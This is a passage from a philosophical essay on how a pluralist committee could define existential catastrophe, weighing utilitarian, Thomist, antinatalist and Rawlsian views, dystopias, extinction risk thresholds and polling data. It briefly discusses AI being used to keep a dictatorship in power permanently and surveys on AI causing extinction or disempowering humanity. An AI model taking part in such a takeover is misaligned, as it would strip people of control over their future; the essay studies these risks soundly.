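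The comfortable society is harder to classify. According to *Dystopia* (2023), an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, Ord sorts unrecoverable dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Nobody wants an "undesired" dystopia, some want an "enforced" one, and most want a "desired" one. The comfortable society would be a desired dystopia if it is a dystopia at all, so a survey of its inhabitants would not settle whether it is one. If it has as many people as a free society would have had, and they are just as happy, a utilitarian would see no loss, but under the moral-powers definition it is a catastrophe however content they are.

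A Thomist would first ask whom the rulers serve. Aquinas distinguished kings from tyrants by whether they seek the common good, not by how much choice they allow their subjects. Rulers who sincerely led people towards virtue might therefore count as good kings. Rulers who kept people content for the rulers' own convenience would be treating them as slaves, who in Aquinas's account exist for someone else's sake. Scholars disagree about how much liberty his politics requires. Jesse Russell has argued that Aquinas's view of government was illiberal. Cavedon, in *Early Stirrings of Modern Liberty in the Thought of St. Thomas Aquinas*, replies that Aquinas favoured participation, a mixed constitution and resistance to tyrants. On Cavedon's reading, a Thomist has more reason to object to a society in which nobody can take part in government.

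Whether a utilitarian counts the replacement of humanity as ruin depends on what the successors feel. *Dystopia* describes an example of Bostrom's in which people hand over more and more work to digital minds until a brilliant and complex civilisation contains no consciousness at all. A utilitarian would call that a disaster. Riedener raises a different problem for the Thomist by asking whether the universe would lose its most valuable part if machines replaced us, or become more valuable because "a more perfect form of reason" lived in it. For Aquinas, humans bear God's image because of their intellect, so a Thomist would have to decide whether a machine could have an intellect in Aquinas's sense. Defenders of the moral-powers definition would have to decide whether successors with both powers count as "humanity".

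When Cotton-Barratt and Ord's expected-value definition was first discussed online, one commenter suggested that proof that the story of Jesus was a hoax would be an existential catastrophe for Christians. Another replied that no value would have been lost, because the Christians would revise their view of what there had been to lose. One of the two authors explained that they had specified objective probabilities to exclude such discoveries, but had deliberately left value subjective.

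That answer covers the case where people discover that their religion is false, but not the case where a true religion disappears. If the purpose of human life is to know God through Christ, a world where nobody will ever again hear of Christ has lost nearly everything, however well its people live. The Thomist might doubt that God would allow this, since Catholics traditionally believe that the Church will last until the end of time, but she would hardly deny that it would be ruinous.

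Under the moral-powers definition, whether the religion's disappearance counts as a catastrophe depends on how it happened. If a government burned the scriptures and punished belief, it took away liberty of conscience, and a permanent loss of that liberty might count as a catastrophe whichever religion was suppressed. If people lost interest over several centuries, nobody lost either moral power. A utilitarian would ask only whether those people were less happy.

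The Thomist sees near-total loss in the fifth future, the end of Christianity, while the utilitarian sees almost none. Their judgments of the quiet Earth are the reverse. If the committee listed the quiet Earth because it counts as ruin under one doctrine, it would need a good reason not to list the end of Christianity too.

### The quiet Earth in numbers

Greaves's condition lets us say how large the utilitarian's loss would be. An event counts as an existential catastrophe if it removes more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the expected value that immediate, painless extinction would remove.

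We need an event to apply this to, because Greaves points out that never settling space might be a "non-event". Suppose that every government signs an unbreakable treaty that keeps humanity on Earth. We use Riedener's figure of $10^{17}$ future lives for a settled Earth and stipulate the other figures. Without the treaty, humanity has a 1% chance of expanding into space, in which case $10^{30}$ people will live, and a 99% chance of staying on Earth. Every life is equally good, and value is proportional to the number of lives.

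Before the treaty, the expected number of future lives is

$$0.01\times10^{30}+0.99\times10^{17}\approx10^{28}$$

After it, the number is $10^{17}$, and after extinction it would be zero. The treaty therefore removes

$$\frac{10^{28}-10^{17}}{10^{28}}=1-10^{-11}$$

of what extinction would remove, or 99.999999999%. That is far above $\alpha$, whether we set it at 50% or 90%. For the total utilitarian, the treaty is almost exactly as bad as killing everyone painlessly, even though there was a 99% chance that it would change nothing.

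Under the moral-powers definition, the treaty causes no loss. The Thomist can even use Greaves's condition and still deny that the treaty is a catastrophe. Suppose she values the settled Earth at 100 and the expansion at 110, because she thinks the expansion would be splendid but would bring nobody closer to God. The expected value before the treaty is then 100.1, so the treaty removes 0.1, about a tenth of one percent.

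In the discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, one commenter was not sure he would call it a catastrophe to rule out a single unlikely outcome, even if that outcome accounted for nearly all the expected value. Another participant replied that Bostrom had exactly this in mind, since people normally want to count getting stuck on a path that stops further progress as a catastrophe, even if billions of people live well on it.

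Investigating whether humanity is likely to expand into space would do almost nothing to settle the committee's disagreement, which is about whether ten times as many lives are ten times as good. With $\alpha$ at 50%, the treaty stops counting as a catastrophe only if the chance of expansion is below about one in ten trillion.

Greaves discusses a term that might help them, "existential eucatastrophe", which Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested for an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad. If humanity was almost certain to stay on Earth anyway, successful expansion would be a eucatastrophe and staying would not be a catastrophe, so the utilitarian could hope for expansion without counting a quiet future on Earth as ruin. But with these figures, "almost certain" would have to mean a chance of expansion below the same one in ten trillion, so he could accept this classification only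 as a concession.

### Listing dystopias instead of ideals

Apart from the view that only extinction counts as ruin, the doctrines come closest to agreeing about the cruel dictatorship, though they object to different features of it. The utilitarian objects to the misery, the defender of the moral powers to the lack of choice, and the Thomist to rulers who obstruct virtue. Each might stop objecting if the regime changed one thing. The utilitarian, for example, would have no complaint if its subjects were happy.

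Cremer and Kemp suggest that it may be easier to specify dystopias that "most value theories wouldn't want" than to agree on humanity's potential. They also claim that nobody can identify a dystopia without first defining what is valuable. These claims are compatible, because the members of a committee can each judge a future by their own values and still reach the same verdict. Cremer and Kemp are right that people need substantive values to recognise ruin, but it does not follow that everyone needs the same ones.

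Agreement should also be easier about the worst futures. People need food, safety from violence and some ability to think and speak in order to pray, do research or enjoy themselves. People who disagree about what these things are for can therefore still agree that a world with none of them is terrible.

The blogger Scott Alexander invented a world that would probably belong on the list. *Dystopia* explains that everyone there must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anyone who breaks the rules. Every citizen hates the system, but nobody can safely be the first to stop. If nobody ever escaped, the utilitarian would call this ruin because of the pain. The citizens can still see that their society is unjust, but they can't act on that judgement or live by their own idea of a good life. A Thomist would find no common good in that society.

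A list limited to futures that are terrible by every standard would have a serious gap. A tyrant could stay off it by being decent in one respect, such as feeding people well or letting them worship, because at least one doctrine might then no longer regard his rule as ruin. Real dictators often make such concessions because doing so makes them safer. The committee could easily end up listing nightmares that nobody expects and omitting the regimes that people fear.

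Ord describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a civilisation locked into a terrible form, "with little or no value". Most people would accept that description but could disagree about which futures fit it. *Dystopia* notes that, on classical utilitarianism, a world in which everyone permanently lives as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries might qualify, because it would miss most of the possible happiness. A utilitarian and a Thomist could both accept "dystopia" as the name for a bad future but apply it to different worlds.

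Cremer and Kemp also ask researchers to separate risks that look threatening across a broad range of values from those that are threatening only on a particular view of humanity's potential. The committee could do this with two lists. Cruel dictatorship would go on the shared list, and the quiet Earth and the loss of Christianity on a second, each labelled with the doctrines that regard it as ruin. The public could then at least see which warnings depended on whose values.

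### What "permanent" means

Even the shared entry, a permanent dictatorship, is hard to apply, because it can be unclear whether a regime counts as permanent. Greaves illustrates this with "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", a case that resembles Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example of a totalitarian takeover. The regime will very probably last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it.

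If humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible, the takeover has not reduced it, because people might still escape and reach that future. On a strict reading, nothing would ever reduce it. Greaves notes that even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could conceivably restore humanity atom by atom. Ord considers another reading, on which potential is the value we could expect if humanity acted as well as possible. But then a dictatorship also leaves our potential intact, because humanity acting as well as possible would include the dictator resigning.

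"Permanent" therefore has to mean "very unlikely to end". The committee could choose a threshold, such as a chance of recovery no higher than 1%. The threshold would be arbitrary, but neither doctrine would obviously gain from it. If the unlikely escape did happen, people could still call the takeover a catastrophe. Greaves would call the takeover an existential catastrophe and the escape a eucatastrophe.

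The trouble starts when the committee asks how much the 1% is worth. Suppose that escaping would restore the earlier prospects, with $10^{28}$ expected lives. The dictatorship then leaves

$$0.01\times10^{28}=10^{26}$$

expected lives in a free future, and removes 99% of the expected value. It is a catastrophe if $\alpha$ is 50% or 90%. But $10^{26}$ is a billion times the $10^{17}$ lives that remain after the treaty. The utilitarian would therefore much prefer the dictatorship with its narrow escape hatch to a free and peaceful Earth that nobody can leave. Even if every life under the dictatorship were as bad as an ordinary life is good, this would barely affect his total. With $\alpha$ at 99.5%, the peaceful treaty would count as an existential catastrophe and the dictatorship would not. The Thomist would think this absurd, and so would most other people.

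The probability may also depend on a doctrine. Aquinas wrote that when no human help is available against a tyrant, people should turn to God, who can soften a cruel ruler's heart or remove him. A Thomist who takes this literally will put the chance of escape above 1% on the same political evidence. The committee could ask her to leave providence out of the estimate, as Rawls would, but she would think that this standard for permanence omits the most important fact.

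Another question is when the catastrophe happens. In another of Greaves's examples, AI keeps a dictatorship in power forever, but only the dictatorship's inner circle knows this, and everyone else still has hope. If the public finds out years later, its expectations collapse. Greaves thinks the takeover was the catastrophe and the discovery only revealed it. She therefore asks what would follow if an event happened, not what we would infer from learning that it had. This dates the catastrophe without relying on any theory of the good, so at least this part of the definition need not divide the committee.

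### What "oppression" means

Porter and Gibbons count "universal human oppression" as an existential catastrophe if humanity can never recover from it. They think justice may permit some liberal governments without an equal vote, so the lack of one cannot be enough to count as oppression. If a council of experts governed the world forever and respected every other basic liberty, they would presumably not call it oppression. A committed democrat might, and she would then see their definition as taking a side on one of the main questions in politics.

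The committee could try to avoid the word by listing things an observer could check, such as torture, killing people for their beliefs, and imprisoning them without trial. A Thomist could add several items from Aquinas, whose tyrants seize property, shed blood for no reason, and forbid marriages and shared meals to keep people from learning to trust one another. The utilitarian would accept most of these as reliable signs of misery. Such a list also covers Alexander's world, where everybody suffers but nobody in particular is the oppressor.

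That definition of "oppression" does not cover a comfortable society whose schools leave nobody able to imagine dissent, because its regime has no need for torture or prisons. To include it, the committee would have to say that contentment is bad if people could never have questioned it. The utilitarian denies this, and the Thomist might accept it only for some regimes. The committee can therefore specify "oppression" without reopening the dispute only if it leaves that society out.

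### Counting options without valuing them

A bolder way to keep values out would be to call an event ruinous if it greatly reduces the number of options open to humanity, whether or not those options are good. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition credits Daniel Dewey with a similar suggestion and thinks it is "kind of doomed". The commenter suspects that an objective count would end up measuring something physical that we no longer care about, such as how many particles we have, how many ways they can be arranged, or how much energy is available.

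He is probably right, because nobody can count options without first deciding when two of them are different. If every arrangement of atoms is a separate option, then blowing up a city and turning it into a cloud of hot gas would vastly increase the number of options.

Measuring ruin by the number of options people lose would still require value judgements. On a bare count, a government could ban every religion and make up for it with a million new flavours of ice cream. To explain why this is a bad exchange, we have to say that some differences between options matter more than others. The count would also not be neutral between the committee members. The treaty would look disastrous, since someone who can reach the stars has far more places to live than someone who must stay on Earth. The end of Christianity would look like a small loss, one way of life among thousands, although the Thomist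 thinks it is the one that matters most.

A more modest version avoids counting. If one event leaves open everything that another does and something more, it leaves us more options, whatever they are worth. But few of the futures in the table can be compared this way. A permanent ban on replacing humans closes off the utilitarian's favourite futures, and actual replacement closes off the Thomist's, so neither leaves open everything that the other does. Closing off an option is also not always a loss. Nobody on the committee would call the permanent abolition of slavery ruin, even though it would leave humanity with fewer possible futures.

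## Doctrines that do not regard extinction as a loss

The Thomist and the utilitarian disagree about which futures it would be bad to lose, but both think it would be bad to lose some. Other citizens would not mind human extinction if it happened in the right way, and a few would prefer it. If the committee wants a concept of ruin that people of all reasonable doctrines can share, it has to include these people or explain why it excludes them.

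### Four kinds of dissent

The philosopher David Benatar argued in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that coming into existence is always a serious harm and that having children is always wrong. His main argument rests on an asymmetry, in which the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Someone who never exists therefore avoids all the pain of life and is deprived of nothing. Benatar concludes that it would be better if people stopped having children and humanity died out. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (2025) points out that the antinatalist prefers extinction even if the additional people would have been happy and would have made nobody else worse off.

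Benatar would welcome extinction, but he does not want anyone to die sooner or be killed to bring it about. *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?* (Leak, 2026) examines two of his reasons for thinking death bad: it deprives a person of the good things in life, and it annihilates her. Leak regards it as unresolved whether antinatalism nevertheless implies that death is better than living on.

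Strict negative utilitarians hold that only suffering counts. R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that, on this view, a ruler who could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly would have a duty to do it. So a strict negative utilitarian has no basic objection to extinction, or even to killing, if nobody suffers. Most people who give priority to reducing suffering hold milder views, on which happiness also counts and killing may be wrong in itself.

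The committee's utilitarian is closer to this group than he might think. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, imagines a donor who can support either a "Happy Future Fund" or a "Quiet End Foundation", which works for a peaceful, painless end to humanity. Efforts to secure a long happy future also slightly raise the chance of a long miserable one, in which, for example, a small oligarchy enslaves everyone else. A donor who maximises expected value would probably still choose the fund, but Pettigrew thinks expected value is the wrong guide for people who dislike risk. He describes a birdwatcher choosing between a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species and one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected number, 50, but choosing the first hardly seems irrational.

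Some invented numbers show what this does to the case for survival. Suppose that survival has a 60% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 40% chance of leading to one worth −100, and that extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 20. In the theory Pettigrew uses, which Lara Buchak developed, a risk-averse person starts from the worst outcome and gives less than full weight to her chance of doing better. If she squares that chance, survival is worth

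$$-100+0.6^2\times200=-28$$

and she prefers extinction. The utilitarian could change sides in this way without changing his mind about what makes a life good. Pettigrew expects many readers to find the conclusion troubling, and he looks for ways to resist it.

In a 2018 New York Times essay, which Gulf News reprinted as *Would human extinction be a tragedy?*, the philosopher Todd May tentatively argues that human extinction might be a tragedy and still make the world better, because of the harm humans do to other animals. He grants that the world would lose art, science and a kind of wonder that other animals probably lack. But he thinks we should not sacrifice even one person to save the works of Shakespeare. If culture can't justify one innocent death, he argues, it can hardly justify what humans do to animals through factory farming, climate change and habitat destruction. Mogensen quotes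 an earlier philosopher, Paul Taylor, who thought other living things would most likely greet our disappearance with a hearty "Good riddance!"

May's argument has a gap, because someone may refuse to kill a person to preserve Shakespeare's plays simply because killing is wrong, without thinking that one life outweighs the plays. His other example, in which rescuers at the Louvre save several people and leave the art behind, avoids that problem but offers little help in weighing all of human life against the suffering of chickens. His view also depends on how humans behave. In a summary of his later book, *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race*, he estimates that an average American eats nearly 22 pigs and 1,560 chickens in a lifetime, but says that humanity's continued existence would be easier to justify if people farmed less cruelly and cleared less forest.

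The fourth kind of dissenter expects the world to end because God intends it to. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, the psychologist Matthew Billet and three colleagues surveyed 1,409 Americans, including Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. Nearly a third thought the world would end in their lifetime. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that evangelicals and Muslims were especially likely to expect a divine cause, and tended to see the end as a step towards something better. These believers might not call the event extinction, since many of them expect the dead to rise.

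Such beliefs are a poor guide to what someone will do about a particular danger. Participants who thought God would cause the end were less willing to support extreme action against global risks. But the extreme actions included martial law and spending a huge share of the national budget, so a person could oppose them and still want safer laboratories. Those who thought the end would be good were more willing to support such action, which puzzled the researchers. A believer can also accept Riedener's reply that trusting in providence does not excuse carelessness. She may welcome an end caused by God and still regard extinction caused by a weapons programme as mass murder.

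### What makes a doctrine unreasonable

In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls started from a reasonable person, who is willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them if others do. Such a person also accepts the "burdens of judgment", Rawls's term for the causes of reasonable disagreement, such as complicated evidence, vague concepts and different experiences of life. She therefore thinks it wrong to use state power to suppress other reasonable views. Rawls did not call a doctrine unreasonable for being false, gloomy or unpopular.

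A reasonable doctrine is one that people like this could affirm. Rawls asked only that it give a fairly coherent account of what matters in life and, normally, that it belong to some tradition of thought. He deliberately kept the standard loose because a stricter one might exclude views arbitrarily. Doctrines are unreasonable if they reject the essentials of a constitutional democracy, for instance by requiring the state to enforce one religion or to deny some citizens their basic liberties.

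By this test, an antinatalist can be reasonable. She can vote, obey the law and respect her neighbours' freedom to have children while thinking it seriously wrong to have them, much as vegetarians live among people who eat meat. She need not reject Rawls's idea of society as cooperation between generations, since she can believe that we owe fair treatment to anyone who is born and still wish that nobody were. Like a pacifist whose taxes support an army, she may campaign against government funding for maternity wards but cannot veto it.

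An antinatalist would become unreasonable if she tried to impose her view. A virus that secretly made everyone infertile would kill nobody, but it would take away a choice that other people have a right to make. A law against having children would be almost as bad, even if antinatalists had won an election. They could defend the law on liberal grounds, since states already stop parents from harming their children, but their case depends on the claim that even a happy life harms the person who lives it, and reasonable people disagree about that. The same restriction on imposing contested views protects the antinatalist from a government that wants to force her to bear children for the sake of the species.

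The strict negative utilitarian is harder to include, because her doctrine requires her to use Smart's weapon if she gets it. She may obey the law for now because she expects an attempt to fail and cause more suffering, but that would only be a modus vivendi. If she would use the weapon, the committee can set her doctrine aside because it requires her to kill people who have not agreed to die, and it need not decide whether humanity's future is worth having. This partly answers Raz's worry that anyone who excludes such dissenters must rely on a disputed view of what is valuable. The committee still relies on the moral view that people have a right to their lives, but liberal politics could hardly do without it.

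### Whether a ban on killing is enough

Since most of the dissenters object to killing, the committee might ask them to agree only that nobody may kill people without their consent. Benatar could accept this because he thinks death is bad for those who already exist. So could May, who says that requiring living people to end their lives would cause great suffering to those with much to lose, whereas people who never exist have no lives to sacrifice. The religious believer could accept it because a commandment forbids killing. All three therefore have reason to oppose nuclear war and to support strict rules for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

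A ban on killing does not cover the asteroid, because nobody would be doing the killing. The committee would have to add that the state should protect people from early and violent death. An antinatalist could then support the telescope because, in the earlier example, it would save an expected 8,000 people now alive. But it would also allow an expected ten billion more people to be born, and she thinks each would suffer a serious harm. If she added up harms as the utilitarian adds up benefits, she would vote against it. She can support it only if she holds that protecting living people comes first, however many births follow. May needs a similar priority, since human survival means more factory farms unless people change.

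Even with this addition, the agreement would not cover a gradual, voluntary end like that of the childless generation. The utilitarian and the Thomist would both regret it, but the antinatalist would think people had acted rightly. The committee can't list it as a catastrophe without overruling her, and she can't ask the others to welcome it.

In practice, this disagreement may not matter much. Voluntary extinction requires almost everyone to stop having children, and if some people continue, their descendants will populate the world. Those who don't regard extinction as a loss could also agree with those who do about some of the details. Benatar accepts that the last generation would bear heavy burdens, so he has reason to want someone, or something, to look after its oldest members.

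### Catastrophes the dissenters would recognise

Greaves observes that people who do not think extinction very bad would probably still find the concept of existential catastrophe useful, and would probably apply it to some other events, such as a totalitarian takeover that technology makes permanent. But they could not use her formula, because it measures every loss against the loss from extinction. She leaves open what they should use instead, since the best choice is likely to depend on why they do not regret extinction. For people concerned about animals, she suggests a benchmark that counts only the intrinsic value of human lives. May and the utilitarian could then agree that a dictatorship had destroyed most of that value, though May would still have to consider more than this to judge how bad the dictatorship was overall.

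Someone who gives priority to reducing suffering would rank a cruel, permanent dictatorship among the worst possible futures, perhaps alongside the spread of factory farming to other planets. Benatar would have to add the future utilitarians most favour, a galaxy with $10^{52}$ happy people. If every new life is a serious harm, as he argues, that future is worse than any other yet proposed.

This changes which definition looks neutral. When the committee had only two members, counting only extinction was the obvious compromise. Once the dissenters join, extinction as such no longer belongs on the shared list. The violent death of everyone stays on it, for those who put living people first. Permanent cruel tyranny, which the extinction-only definition omits, has a better claim to be on the list than extinction does.

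### How many people regret extinction

Rawls thought that a lasting democratic regime needs the willing support of at least a substantial majority of its politically active citizens, so the number of dissenters matters too.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. They then adapted a thought experiment of Derek Parfit's, in which participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, also said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Anyone who chose the second and third thought extinction uniquely bad.

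The researchers randomly assigned most participants to other versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people unable to have children but killed nobody. A third included a reminder about long-term consequences, and a fourth described a very long and wonderful future for any survivors. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

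| Version | British sample (1,251 people) | American sample (855) | Oxford students (196) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| People become infertile | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Wonderful future for survivors | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Most people apparently think first of the victims, which fits the committee's emphasis on killing. The infertility version comes closest to the gradual end. Even in that version, 83% of British participants and 92% of Americans ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, with the loss of all fertility as the worst, so most people seem to mind an end in which nobody is killed. But the participants were judging a disaster, and they might feel differently about an end that people freely chose. Also, only those who gave the expected ranking got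 the follow-up question. In the British group that considered deaths, this excluded 44 of 257 people, who may include some of the dissenters.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys that asked more directly whether extinction within the next hundred years would be good, bad or neither. The surveys covered 185 Americans in 2022, 143 people in China in 2023 and another 251 Americans in 2024. In each sample, between 66% and 70% said it would be bad, 21% to 27% said neither, and 7% to 9% said it would be good. Answers were very similar in the two countries, but the samples were small and came from online panels, and the researchers excluded 59 of the 202 Chinese participants for failing an attention check.

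If these figures are roughly right, few people would welcome extinction, but nearly a third do not call it bad. Some of that third may follow a doctrine like May's, and others may never have thought about it. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. Most also pictured a catastrophe with great suffering, although on average they still tended to think extinction bad without it. Better American figures may come from ORI's *The End of the World*, which runs until 2028 and plans nationally representative surveys, partly because some people may be indifferent to extinction or favour it.

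Polls about artificial intelligence are larger but measure something different. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), a comparison for Our World in Data, includes a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll on how concerned Americans were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. About 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports that another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

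An answer to Quinnipiac's question reflects how likely a respondent thinks the threat is and how much she would mind, but not why she would mind. The unconcerned quarter could include engineers who think the danger is imaginary and antinatalists who would not regret extinction. The concerned majority could include a Thomist, a utilitarian and a father who is thinking only of his daughters. An antinatalist could also truthfully say she was very concerned, because she does not want a machine to kill her. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. The "don't care" in the title goes too far, since a voter may name rent and health insurance as her two issues and still dread the end of the world.

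## What evidence and what costs can be justified to everyone

Suppose the committee has drawn up a short list of catastrophes, and even the antinatalist accepts that it should include everyone's violent death. A physicist then warns that a planned experiment might, on some far-fetched assumptions, destroy the Earth. Everyone on the committee agrees that this would be ruin, but they still have to decide whether to believe her, and how much money, science or convenience people should give up to reduce the danger.

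### Uncontroversial science

Rawls's limit on evidence allows common sense and uncontroversial science but not, for example, elaborate and disputed economic theories. The limit is sensible because people should be able to check a government's case for coercing them, which is hard when the case depends on a theory that only some specialists accept.

Porter and Gibbons think asteroids, nuclear war and engineered pandemics pass this test, though in 2024 they considered AI still open to debate. In their view, the parties in the original position need to know only that some existential risks are more than negligible, not their exact probabilities.

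That seems right for asteroids but less clear for nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are about 5% for a full-scale nuclear war but only 0.1% for one that destroys humanity's potential. They also note that some scientists doubt whether smoke from burning cities would cool the climate as severely as others predict. Everyone agrees that such a war would be horrific, but a committee that counts only extinction needs to know whether it could kill everybody, which depends partly on how much the smoke would cool the climate. Porter and Gibbons can reply that they claim only a possibility, but that is a weak claim, since a great many things are possible.

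Rawls also left it unclear when science is controversial, as Jønch-Clausen and Kappel (2016) point out in *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason*. They argue too that he never justified excluding controversial beliefs and methods. Some citizens reject evolution or vaccines, and if their objections were enough to make a finding controversial, governments could use very little science.

Badano and Bonotti (2019), in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*, use a distinction from Kevin Vallier to defend a looser rule than the strictest view, on which a reason is public only if every citizen can accept it as her own. Under their rule, citizens need to share only the standards by which they judge one another's reasons. Climate scientists disagree about what particular models predict but agree on the scientific method, so a citizen may appeal to a disputed prediction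 as long as she has made no gross error. Badano and Bonotti take the standards of science from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who thought a good theory should be accurate, consistent, broad in scope and simple, and should lead to new findings.

Most people could not apply those standards to climatology. Catriona McKinnon concludes that Rawls's rule excludes expert judgments from political debate because they are not products of common sense. Badano and Bonotti reply that people have to specialise, and that any normal citizen could have learned to check the climatologists' work if she had trained in their field instead of her own.

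They also require citizens to agree that the standards apply to the subject in question. This excludes proofs of God's existence, because many people who accept conceptual analysis elsewhere deny that we can use it to learn anything about the supernatural.

The second condition could also exclude forecasts of human extinction. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event from past frequencies, so they rely on near misses, statistical models and trends. A sceptic who accepted everything that computer scientists measure about AI, but denied that anyone can turn it into a probability of catastrophe, would have to say much the same about engineered pandemics, since none has ever killed everyone either. Porter and Gibbons drew the line between AI and the other risks, but if this difficulty is what makes a risk controversial, the line falls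 between asteroids, whose orbits and craters we can study, and nearly everything that humans might do to themselves.

### When experts disagree

Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. At least half of the respondents therefore put the chance at 5% or lower. Ord's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from AI over a century is higher, at 10%. Shulman and Thornley admit that such surveys are unreliable, because researchers' answers to an earlier one changed implausibly with the wording of the questions.

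One could conclude that the danger is too controversial to use in public justification. But anybody can read the survey, and the fact that many informed people take a danger seriously is itself a public fact. A citizen doesn't have to decide which experts are right before she acts on it. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in ten that Ord's 10% is correct, and otherwise no danger at all. Her own estimate should then be

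$$0.1\times10\%+0.9\times0\%=1\%$$

By comparison, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) cites an estimate of about one in a hundred million per year, or one in a million per century, for an impact by an asteroid ten kilometres across. Someone who voted for the asteroid telescope and is 90% sure that the worried experts are wrong would still have an estimate of the risk they warn about that is ten thousand times larger than the one for the asteroid.

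I think this argument is good enough to get a disputed risk onto the agenda, but it settles little else. She has no shared method for deciding whether the worried experts have one chance in ten of being right or one in a thousand. Precaution also burdens people who reject the forecast. Shulman and Thornley point out that very cautious regulation of technology might deprive people alive now of cures for diseases. *Science as Public Reason and the Controversiality Objection* (2021) discusses the general problem of how a democracy should answer sincere, rational and well-informed citizens who object to a coercive law because they distrust the science behind it. Someone who thinks the AI forecasts are guesswork might fit that description.

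Who reports the disagreement also matters. In *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries*, Badano starts from the view, increasingly common among philosophers of science, that scientists cannot keep value judgments out of their work. He argues that scientists who advise policy makers therefore have a duty to follow public reason, which Rawls had placed only on judges, officials and candidates. An adviser makes such a value judgment when she chooses between reporting her best guess and the worst case she can't rule out.

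### How small a chance is small enough

Kent's paper shows what can happen when scientists make that judgment alone. Around 1999, some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in the US, might produce a "killer strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible. Two groups also sought reassurance from cosmic rays, which have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon.

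This evidence gives only an upper bound on the risk, and the true risk may well be zero. One group's main bound was two in a hundred million over the collider's ten-year life, and it called that bound "safe and stringent". The other group at first wrote that a bound of roughly one in ten thousand left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent objected.

Kent multiplied the bounds by the number of people alive, then about six billion. The "safe and stringent" bound allows as many as 120 expected deaths. He doubted that the government would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Standard risk analysis treats a small chance of killing everyone as at least as bad as the certain loss of the same expected number of lives. The leader of one panel called Kent's multiplication "absurd".

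He then compared the bounds with British policy on nuclear waste, which tolerates a risk of no more than about one in a million per year of killing a handful of people, say five. To be equally strict about killing everyone, we would need a yearly risk no higher than about

$$\frac{10^{-6}\times5}{6\times10^{9}}\approx10^{-15}$$

Kent then counted future lives and reached the same total as Riedener, about $10^{17}$, or ten million times the number of people alive now. Including these lives lowers the acceptable risk to $10^{-22}$ per year.

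The Thomist and the utilitarian could accept the same physics, agree that the destruction of the Earth would be ruin, and still adopt risk limits that differ by a factor of ten million. Nobody could show by argument alone that an experiment meets the stricter limit, since the chance of a mistake in the argument is far higher than $10^{-22}$. Kent thought more research could have greatly tightened the bounds on the collider's risk, but he accepted that a strict policy might delay or prevent some interesting experiments.

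Several people involved in collider policy had discussed another standard, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about $10^{-9}$ per year. This is a million times more permissive than the standard Kent derived from nuclear waste. Kent was not persuaded by it, since a factory is not entitled to poison a few thousand people just because everyone alive will die within about 120 years.

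Kent also considered the objection that people care about many things besides staying alive. He replied that policy counts lives because more people share that value, and hold it more strongly, than most others. Basing extinction-risk policy on something else would require a fairly firm consensus about what that should be, and "no such consensus seems to exist at the moment". He therefore had a common measure for the immediate deaths but none for the loss of future generations. He thought policy on that loss should follow the majority view once people had debated it. Rawls would want more than a majority, at least where basic justice is at stake. More practically, Kent proposed agreeing on acceptable limits before anyone plans a particular experiment, and involving experts who have no stake in it.

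### Paying what citizens would pay

Shulman and Thornley propose that governments fund any measure against catastrophe that passes an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the method American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. Governments could then set a budget without first agreeing on the value of the future. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, so their argument also covers disasters from which humanity would recover.

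They start with Ord's figures for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is

$$1-(0.90\times0.97\times0.95)\approx17\%$$

Spread evenly over the century, this is about 1.85% per decade. At least five of every nine people would die, so an American alive today has roughly a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, about ten times her chance of dying in a car accident.

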